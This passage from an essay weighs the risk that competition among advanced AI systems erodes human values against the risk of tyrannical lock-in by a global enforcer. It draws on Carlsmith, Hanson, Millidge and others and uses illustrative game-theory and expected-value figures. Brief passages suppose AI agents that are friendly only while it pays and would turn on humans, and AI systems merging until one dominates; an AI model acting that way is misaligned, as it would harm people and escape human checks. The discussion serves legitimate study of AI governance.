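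That advantage has to outweigh the cost of looking after people who no longer produce anything. If AI earns a return of 50% a year on investment, a liberal country whose people consume a fifth of the return grows by 40% a year, while an autocracy whose rulers allow only 4% of it for consumption grows by 48%. If the two economies start at equal size, the autocracy's is twice as large after about twelve and a half years. At a return of 5%, with the same shares consumed, this would take about ninety years, giving the democracy much more time to benefit from its rival's mistakes.

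Goldstein and Salib imagine a vast federation in which distant societies govern themselves and share only some basic rules for keeping the peace. Such a federation could protect its liberal members from one another, but they don't explain how it would deal with a power that refused to join and grew faster than its members. Any joint defence would depend on the kind of agreement among powers that liberalism was supposed to make less necessary.

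### Votes that anyone can copy

Goldstein and Salib admit that AI would break the rule of one person, one vote. Companies can create AI systems cheaply and shape the systems' goals, whereas raising a child is expensive and parents can't choose the child's politics in any detail. If it cost $100 to create an AI system and run it long enough to vote, someone could match the votes of 150 million people for $15 billion, and elections would go to whoever could afford the most computers.

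They suggest several protections. The law could deny votes to AI systems built to serve a particular person, who already has a vote. It could give votes to systems that have their own preferences, but limit their total share of the vote or how often they copy themselves. It could also require some random variation in the political views of new copies, or require that all of them hold basic liberal values. Most of these rules would have to be part of a constitution, so that a temporary majority couldn't remove them.

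Limiting AI systems' total share of the votes would help less than it seems to. If they held 20% of the votes and all voted the same way, their candidate would need just over 37.5% of human votes to win a majority. Randomly varying the AI systems' views would break up the bloc, but somebody would have to decide how wide a range to include. Requiring liberal values in every new voter would be the most reliable protection, but it would also be a form of value lock-in. The designers would have to define "liberal", and an electorate built to agree with them might never correct a mistake in the definition.

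### Competition as the source of good values

Goldstein and Salib defend competition because good institutions can make it serve people, while Robin Hanson defends selection itself. He argues that cultures stay healthy only while harmful habits put them at a disadvantage. Without that pressure, habits drift and nothing corrects them. In his account, most selection came from war in the farming era and from capitalism in the early industrial era. Since then, nations and fast-changing cultural movements have limited capitalism. Wealth and peace have also let people indulge attitudes inherited from foragers, including the belief that a community must suppress dangerous competition to protect its shared values.

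Hanson thinks this drift may bring down the present civilisation, and that groups such as the Amish, who have many children and keep outsiders at a distance, would then replace it. He would rather let capitalism run most of society. He suggests, for example, running governments for profit and having investors pay parents to raise children likely to earn a lot. He hopes unusual achievements such as open inquiry could survive within a culture that was otherwise good at sustaining itself.

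Hanson is right that a culture that cannot sustain itself will not preserve anything for long. But a habit can be maladaptive, meaning bad at surviving and spreading, without being bad for the people who have it. A couple who want one child and have one are not making a mistake, even if their society shrinks. Hanson also says that selection among foragers rewarded people who pretended to serve the group while plotting with their allies, which is a reason to doubt that selection should decide what survives.

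Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, is more hopeful about what selection favours. In a December 2025 talk in San Diego, he pointed out that plankton compete fiercely in water that is much the same everywhere, yet no single species has replaced the rest. When one species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, so its advantage shrinks. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection.

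Millidge thinks human values also came from competition. Groups that cooperated beat individuals who didn't, so people evolved affection for their allies and anger at cheats. He thinks spare resources mostly let values drift at random, whereas Scott Alexander counted them among the things that protect human values from competition. If many AI systems competed, they might develop something like friendship and fairness for the same reasons people did. They might even cooperate better than people, because they could remember every past dealing and perhaps inspect one another's thoughts.

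A standard model from game theory shows how this could work. Two agents each earn 3 points per round if they cooperate. One that cheats earns 5 points in that round, but the other never cooperates again, so each earns 1 point in every later round. If the chance of another round is always *d*, cooperating forever earns an average total of 3 / (1 − *d*) points and cheating earns 5 + *d* / (1 − *d*). Cooperating earns more when *d* is above one half, so even a completely selfish agent should cooperate with a partner it will probably meet again.

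Now suppose one agent is so strong that the other can't punish it. If the strong agent can cheat and still take 4 points in every later round, cheating is worth 5 + 4*d* / (1 − *d*), which is more than 3 / (1 − *d*) for any value of *d*, so it has no selfish reason to cooperate, however often they meet. Millidge lists roughly equal power among the conditions for his argument, along with repeated dealings, reputation and the ability to communicate. Humans might not have roughly equal power in a world of advanced AI.

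People who discussed the talk online argued this point further. One compared cooperating AI systems to corporations, which keep agreements and build reputations, and thought a world of only corporations would be dead. Another cited how humans have treated other animals. A further objection was that an agent can be friendly because friendliness benefits it, without caring about its friends. It would turn on them as soon as that benefit ended, so a world full of such agents could have a lot of cooperation without any friendship.

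Millidge largely conceded, claiming only that competition *can* produce goodness, as he believes it did in human evolution. He accepts that future cooperation might leave humans out, or might not correspond to anything we would call good. He had also suggested in the talk that competition could end itself. Empires stop growing partly because rulers can't trust their generals, but an AI could send a copy of itself to do a general's job. Such systems might grow or merge until only one remained, which would end the balance of power that rewarded cooperation.

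### What might survive in a fully competitive world

Carlsmith asks how much value would be left after a very long period of unrestrained competition. He worries that two things that usually go together tend to separate once strong selection favours only one of them. Something good would be safe only if it were so closely tied to power that no competitor could do without it.

Consciousness might meet this standard if every mind that can model itself is conscious, but Carlsmith is more doubtful about the other goods. Pleasure might survive if it is bound up with getting what one wants. Some people find beauty in anything that works well, such as a gazelle, but Carlsmith doesn't find missiles very beautiful, and factories only a little more so. Cooperation might survive among those with something to offer, though he notes that people often aren't nice to the weak even now.

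A fully competitive world might at least be varied. Carlsmith doubts that agents can be ranked on one scale of competitiveness, since a shark beats a gorilla in water and loses to it on land. If every strategy similarly lost to some other one, the result could resemble an ecosystem more than a universe of identical machines, though it would probably still have wars. He suggests people might feel about such a world roughly as they feel about nature, which some admire and others find horrifying because of the suffering in it.

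An audience member asked whether competition might produce new goods that nobody has thought of. Carlsmith said this was possible but pointed out that any specific thing is unlikely to appear by accident. Competition would give us reason to expect such goods only if they, too, were somehow connected with power.

Despite these possibilities, he still thinks the best futures would require a good deal of restraint on competition, at least against agents that value growth for its own sake. But he fears that this restraint could lead to anything from stagnation and incompetence to full totalitarianism. When someone remarked that he seemed to be describing what liberal democracies already do to capitalism, he agreed that his view wasn't very far from that.

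Carlsmith's position is fairly close to that of Goldstein and Salib, who also want governments to intervene in markets, but they differ over what would justify intervening. Goldstein and Salib look for market failures, such as pollution that harms people who had no part in the sale. If an agent bought a galaxy at a fair price and burned it for fuel, it might harm none of its neighbours and the market would have worked as intended, but Carlsmith would want somebody to be able to stop it.

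## Is the conflict between the two risks unavoidable?

A body strong enough to stop an agent from burning its own galaxy may also be strong enough to prevent its own replacement. This suggests a general argument that no remedy avoids both value erosion and lock-in. No single writer sets the argument out in full, so the version below is reconstructed mostly from Bostrom's case for a singleton and Hanson's objections to central power.

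1. Some ways of life that lack much of what people value will outcompete those that have it, unless somebody reliably blocks them.
2. Anyone who can reliably block them can also block challengers to their own rule.
3. The values that this enforcer protects may be mistaken.
4. So any remedy strong enough to stop erosion risks making a mistake permanent, and any weaker remedy lets erosion continue.

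Bostrom comes close to the second step when he writes that a stable singleton must regulate its domestic affairs so that no internal challenge to its constitution can arise. MacAskill describes a related "lock-in paradox," in which society has to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. He rejects pure laissez-faire because the ideologies that produced the most military power would suppress the others. Replying in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that any power able to limit competition between nations could itself bring about the permanent dominance MacAskill fears, and that MacAskill never considers this danger in his own proposals.

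The conclusion is only that a risk exists, and that risk could be one in two or one in a million. So even if every premise is true, the argument doesn't show that avoiding one danger means accepting an equal amount of the other. The size of the tradeoff depends on how strong the enforcer has to be and how much it has to decide.

### How much competition has to stop

Good values may not be at a disadvantage. After Carlsmith's talk, an audience member pointed out that bad agents can also have scruples that hold them back, such as a dislike of destroying certain things. Carlsmith conceded that his argument is a little "cheat-sy", because it lets him search all possible value systems for one that would beat his own, and actual competition might never produce that one. This is a reason for hope, but it gets weaker the longer competition lasts and the more value systems emerge.

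If such rivals do arise, blocking them might be an endless task. In Forethought's *Consciousness and Competition*, a conversation from November 2025, Carlsmith describes pessimists who find competition wherever there is variation and selection. They think a society would need "a kind of fractal totalitarianism", with control at every scale, to end it. Carlsmith doubts that anyone could stop selection at every level, but he also denies that anyone needs to. Societies today, for example, forbid violence and theft while letting firms compete for customers.

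Animal bodies also survive with only partial control over their cells. Millidge compares a future group of cooperating AI systems to a body, and members that start reproducing for their own benefit to cancer. Some mutations get past a body's defences, but the body limits selection among its cells for long enough to live and have offspring. A society might likewise tolerate a great deal of selection as long as no variant escaped every control. But one line of cells is enough to start a tumour, and a species survives the death of one animal only because there are others. A civilisation that had spread its controls everywhere would have no others to carry on if it failed.

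The first premise is therefore true only of competitors that would otherwise come to dominate the future. If these are a narrow class, such as agents with locust-like values, an enforcer could leave nearly everything else alone.

### Separating force from the choice of values

Ordinary states separate enforcement from the choice of rules fairly well. A bailiff can evict a tenant but can't rewrite housing law. This works because other people pay the bailiffs, judge their conduct and could overpower them. A global enforcer might face similar limits if it were strong but still weaker than everyone else combined.

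Millidge draws this distinction when he says that being more powerful than anybody is very different from being more powerful than everybody. Suppose an enforcer has 30% of the world's military strength and seven other powers have 10% each. If strength adds up, the enforcer can defeat any one of them, or two together, but all seven together could defeat the enforcer by 70% to 30%. The enforcer can stop a violator but can't prevent its own removal, so the second premise is false in this case.

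The premise becomes more plausible as the competitor grows. An enforcer can be quite weak if it catches a dangerous rival while the rival has 1% of the world's strength, but if it waits until the rival has 40%, it must be very strong or find allies. Early detection therefore reduces the danger of both lock-in and erosion, although it requires more surveillance.

The balance also fails if most of the powers want to do what the enforcer is supposed to prevent, as they might in Bostrom's outsourcing scenario. An enforcer strong enough to resist nearly all of them would also be too strong for them to remove if it was wrong. The conflict between the two risks is therefore much harder to avoid when people choose the erosion than when a small, fast-growing group attacks.

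Rules could also limit competitors' size without judging their values. MacAskill suggests international norms or laws to stop any country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops a company from dominating a market. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, also recommends studying institutions that prevent empire and sustain cultural diversity, and argues that diversity doesn't require permanent war. It accuses MacAskill of having no interest in such institutions, which seems too harsh given his proposal on population.

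Inspectors could enforce a population limit by counting people, without asking what they believed, but the limit would still favour some values over others. It would most restrict a religion that prized large families and would hardly affect an automated economy with few people, which might be the more dangerous competitor.

Making a rule bind its enforcer is harder. Expiry clauses help only if someone else can force the enforcer to follow them. Machines that wanted to obey the rule would solve this problem, but they raise the same difficulty as Bostrom's obedient colonisers. Fixing the rule permanently would preserve any mistakes in it, while allowing amendments would give power to whoever can make them. Requiring many independent parties to agree to each amendment would spread this power widely, which is probably the most any design can achieve.

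It is also unclear whether anyone could make such an arrangement last. Hanson points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations don't die of old age, yet their values often change a great deal. Carlsmith told Forethought that permanent bargains require the ability to stabilise a changing world, which may not exist, especially if the parties sign before technology has matured.

If nobody can build a permanent order, tyrannies will eventually end, but so will limits on competition. Someone who thinks lasting restraint is impossible therefore can't object that restraint would be permanent. They can still object that a tyranny lasting a few centuries would be terrible, or that it might only lead to another round of unrestrained competition.

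### Too much control and too little

Carlsmith sees the fear of competition as one side of a wider dispute about the future. Some dangers come from too little control, when many independent actors do as they like and nobody can stop the worst of them. Others come from the control that people propose as a cure, which reminds Carlsmith of Cronus, who in Greek myth swallowed his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. Carlsmith ended his talk by reading Louise Glück's poem "Witchgrass", in which a weed accuses a gardener of blaming it for the death of flowers that were never going to last.

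People who argue for control usually imagine its best version, but Carlsmith warns that they may get a different one. Even without totalitarian rule, the world might be run like a guild or a monopoly, with established groups keeping newcomers out and nobody experimenting or learning very much. In the conversation with Forethought, he adds that institutions without competitors escape pressure and accountability. He concludes that a simple policy of "no more competition" would itself be lock-in.

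Carlsmith doesn't want to preserve present-day culture or human biology, because he thinks current morality is incoherent and people apply it badly. Moral progress may lead to conclusions that make us uncomfortable and that we had no chance to approve in advance. People today can agree on some improvements, such as a world without cancer or one where everyone has a basic standard of living. Beyond these, he expects agreement to break down quickly. An enforcer that protected only what nearly everyone agreed on could still be mistaken, but it would have fewer opportunities to impose its mistakes.

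Carlsmith still favours a good deal of restraint. He places the answer "in the middle", and his interviewer, Fin Moorhouse, compares it to keeping one hand on the steering wheel. Hardly anyone would disagree with that, so it gives little guidance. But some restraint may be necessary for other reasons. Carlsmith notes that societies might want similar powers to stop people from creating minds that maximise suffering, or from using technologies that could destroy everything. If they would have those powers anyway, also using them against locust-like agents would add less danger than creating them from scratch.

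### A rough comparison

The middle is a sensible place to look if the last increments of control prevent little erosion but add a lot of danger. The following comparison comes from none of these writers and uses invented figures. Restraint is worthwhile when

chance of erosion × loss from erosion × share prevented > chance of bad lock-in caused × loss from lock-in

Losses are fractions of the value the future could otherwise have had. Suppose that the chance of serious erosion is 40%, that it would destroy 80% of that value, and that restraint would prevent half of the expected loss. Suppose also that restraint has a 10% chance of causing a bad lock-in that would destroy 90%. Then the two sides are

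0.4 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.16

0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09

and restraint is worthwhile. If the chance of causing a lock-in doubles to 20%, the second figure becomes 0.18 and the answer reverses. The break-even point is just under 18%.

Nobody can estimate these chances well enough to be confident which side of that point a real proposal would fall on. Caplan's guesses at the probability of a lasting global tyranny range from 0.1% to 25%, depending on how many countries remain. If restraint added that much risk, the expected loss would be between about 0.001 and 0.225.

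A weaker remedy can be better than a stronger one. For example, a treaty that prevented only 30% of the expected erosion but had a 2% chance of causing lock-in would prevent 0.096 of loss from erosion and add 0.018 of expected loss from lock-in, for a net gain of 0.078. The stronger remedy has a net gain of only 0.07, because its extra strength prevents a further 0.064 of loss from erosion but adds 0.072 of expected loss from lock-in. It would still be better than no remedy.

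The model leaves out the ordinary downsides of restraint, such as slower growth and fewer discoveries. It also treats erosion and lock-in as separate events, although competition can lock in bad values by itself, and a decaying government might allow erosion while still suppressing its challengers. Restraint might also prevent some lock-ins, for instance by keeping one company or state from outgrowing all the others. In that case, the right-hand side should count only the net increase. Finally, using a single figure for each loss hides the difference between a harsh regime that people could eventually reform and one that lasted forever.

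### Waiting

Bostrom writes that even if only a singleton could prevent erosion in the end, which policies to promote now would be a separate question. By waiting, people might find out whether competition really favours bad values, and better ways of making commitments might let them restrain it with less central power. Hanson adds another reason to wait. He accepts that competition may make values converge in the long run, but he guesses that they would converge much faster if central bodies regulated competition. If he is right, acting early would bring forward the outcome that people hope to avoid.

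Bostrom doubts there would be much time, because uploads could reproduce so quickly that his "long run" might be quite short. Waiting can also change who makes the decision. Bostrom cites a 1953 study of the Hutterites, a Christian group in North America whose women had nine children on average. If all those children survived, stayed in the group and had equally large families, each generation would be four and a half times the size of the last. At that rate, a group that started as one person in a thousand would outnumber a stable population in about five generations, without persuading anyone. Hutterite families have since become much smaller, so it would be a mistake to extend such a trend too far, but uploads could go through five generations before anyone noticed the trend.

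Assadi warns that what the decision-makers want may also change. They might then see no problem, because they would judge the result by their new standards. Early choices can also last a long time without anyone intending a permanent order. Assadi quotes John Adams, who wrote in 1787 that the institutions then being made in America would not wholly wear out for thousands of years, and who thought it vital that they begin right.

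With the same invented figures, suppose that waiting a generation lets people design restraint better, halving the chance that it causes a bad lock-in from 10% to 5%. If the delay also reduces the share of erosion that restraint can prevent from 50% to 45%, the net gain rises from 0.07 to 0.099, so waiting is better. If that share falls to 30%, the net gain drops to 0.051, and acting sooner would have been better. The case for waiting therefore depends on whether people's understanding improves faster than their control declines.

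A late start would not necessarily be hopeless. In the conversation with Forethought, Carlsmith says that if competition ended, only the selection that had happened by then would matter. A winner that still cared somewhat about goodness could then stop and reflect. But he adds that even a being with no rivals left would have to govern a civilisation full of smaller contests, any of which might keep rewarding the pursuit of power.

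### Whether effort would make a difference

Assadi doubts that people can do much about value erosion, now or later. He expects its tractability (how much the best achievable effort would lower its probability) to be low compared with that of more sudden dangers, because the impersonal forces that make erosion likely would also frustrate attempts to stop it. Choosing the future would also require knowing a lot about the distant consequences of present actions, and Assadi leaves open whether anyone could learn enough.

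An example he uses to make a point about world government also shows how hard such foresight is. Someone in the year 600 who wondered which state might one day rule the whole Middle East and North Africa would probably have compared the Persian and Byzantine empires. They would have missed Islam, which had not yet appeared.

In the comparison above, restraint cuts the chance of erosion from 40% to 20%, so the tractability is 0.2. If the best achievable effort cut it only to 38%, the tractability would be 0.02 and the benefit would be 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016. A 1.8% chance of causing lock-in would then cancel the benefit. Low tractability usually means that effort is better spent elsewhere, but here it can also make the effort harmful, because a new global authority might fail to stop erosion and still be powerful enough to become a tyranny.

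Assadi's reasoning has limits. Even if impersonal forces determine most of history, choices could still matter a great deal at a few moments, such as the founding of a constitution or a religion. He names both as cases where particular decisions had lasting effects. Slightly reducing a very large loss may also be worth more than greatly reducing a small one. He suggests in a footnote that promoting coordination among several powers may be more promising than promoting a world government. This fits the comparison, since a modest effort makes sense only if it adds very little risk of lock-in.

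### How moral views change the answer

People who agree on every probability can still disagree about restraint if they disagree about how bad a competitive future would be. If that future would lose only 20% of the possible value, as someone with Hanson's sympathies might think, the benefit of restraint in the original example falls to 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.04, well below the cost of 0.09. If it would contain enough suffering to be worse than an empty universe, the loss exceeds 100%. With a loss of 120%, the benefit is 0.24, and restraint is worthwhile even if it has a 20% chance of causing lock-in.

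Gratitude for past competition isn't a reason to continue it, though some people trust competition because it produced us. Carlsmith makes this point in reply to Forethought with a story about three fish. A process that makes ever bigger fish has replaced a small fish with a middle-sized one, and will next produce a big fish that eats the middle-sized one. The middle-sized fish can be glad that the process got this far and still have good reason to stop it. Whether the big fish would be worse, or only different, is a separate question.

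Others hope that highly intelligent competitors would discover what is truly good and act on it. Carlsmith doubts this, even if there are moral truths to discover. True beliefs about mathematics usually make an agent more powerful, but he imagines a branch of mathematics where false beliefs make it more powerful instead. Strong enough selection might then produce minds that are brilliant at everything else but wrong about that branch. Similarly, competitors might know what is good but lose the motivation to pursue it if that motivation slowed them down.

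Someone unsure which of these views is right could average them. If they give equal weight to a loss of 80% and a loss of 20%, the expected loss is 50% and the benefit is 0.10, barely above the expected harm of 0.09. But someone this unsure about what is valuable should also be less sure that an enforcer would protect the right things, which raises the expected harm. Moral uncertainty therefore weakens the case for enforcing a detailed idea of the good life more than it weakens the case for blocking the few agents that would leave nobody else able to choose. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes a passage in which MacAskill says that if lock-in is coming either way, people should push for values that are open-minded and morally exploratory. Removing the risk of lock-in altogether would be better.

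Hanson suspects that many people want to regulate competition because they believe they already know the best values and fear those values would lose. In an earlier essay, Carlsmith found parts of Hanson's criticism of the AI risk debate implausible but thought it pointed to a real discomfort with trying to control what later minds will value.

An exploratory society would still have to tell moral progress from erosion, since in both cases later generations want things that earlier ones did not. MacAskill judges a change by how it came about. He trusts changes that spread through reason, reflection and empathy, and he denies that faster growth or higher fertility shows that a society is morally better. Hanson doubts that deliberation did much to change values in the past. If Hanson is right, an enforcer that allowed only changes that people were argued into would have blocked most of the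 moral progress that MacAskill wants to continue.
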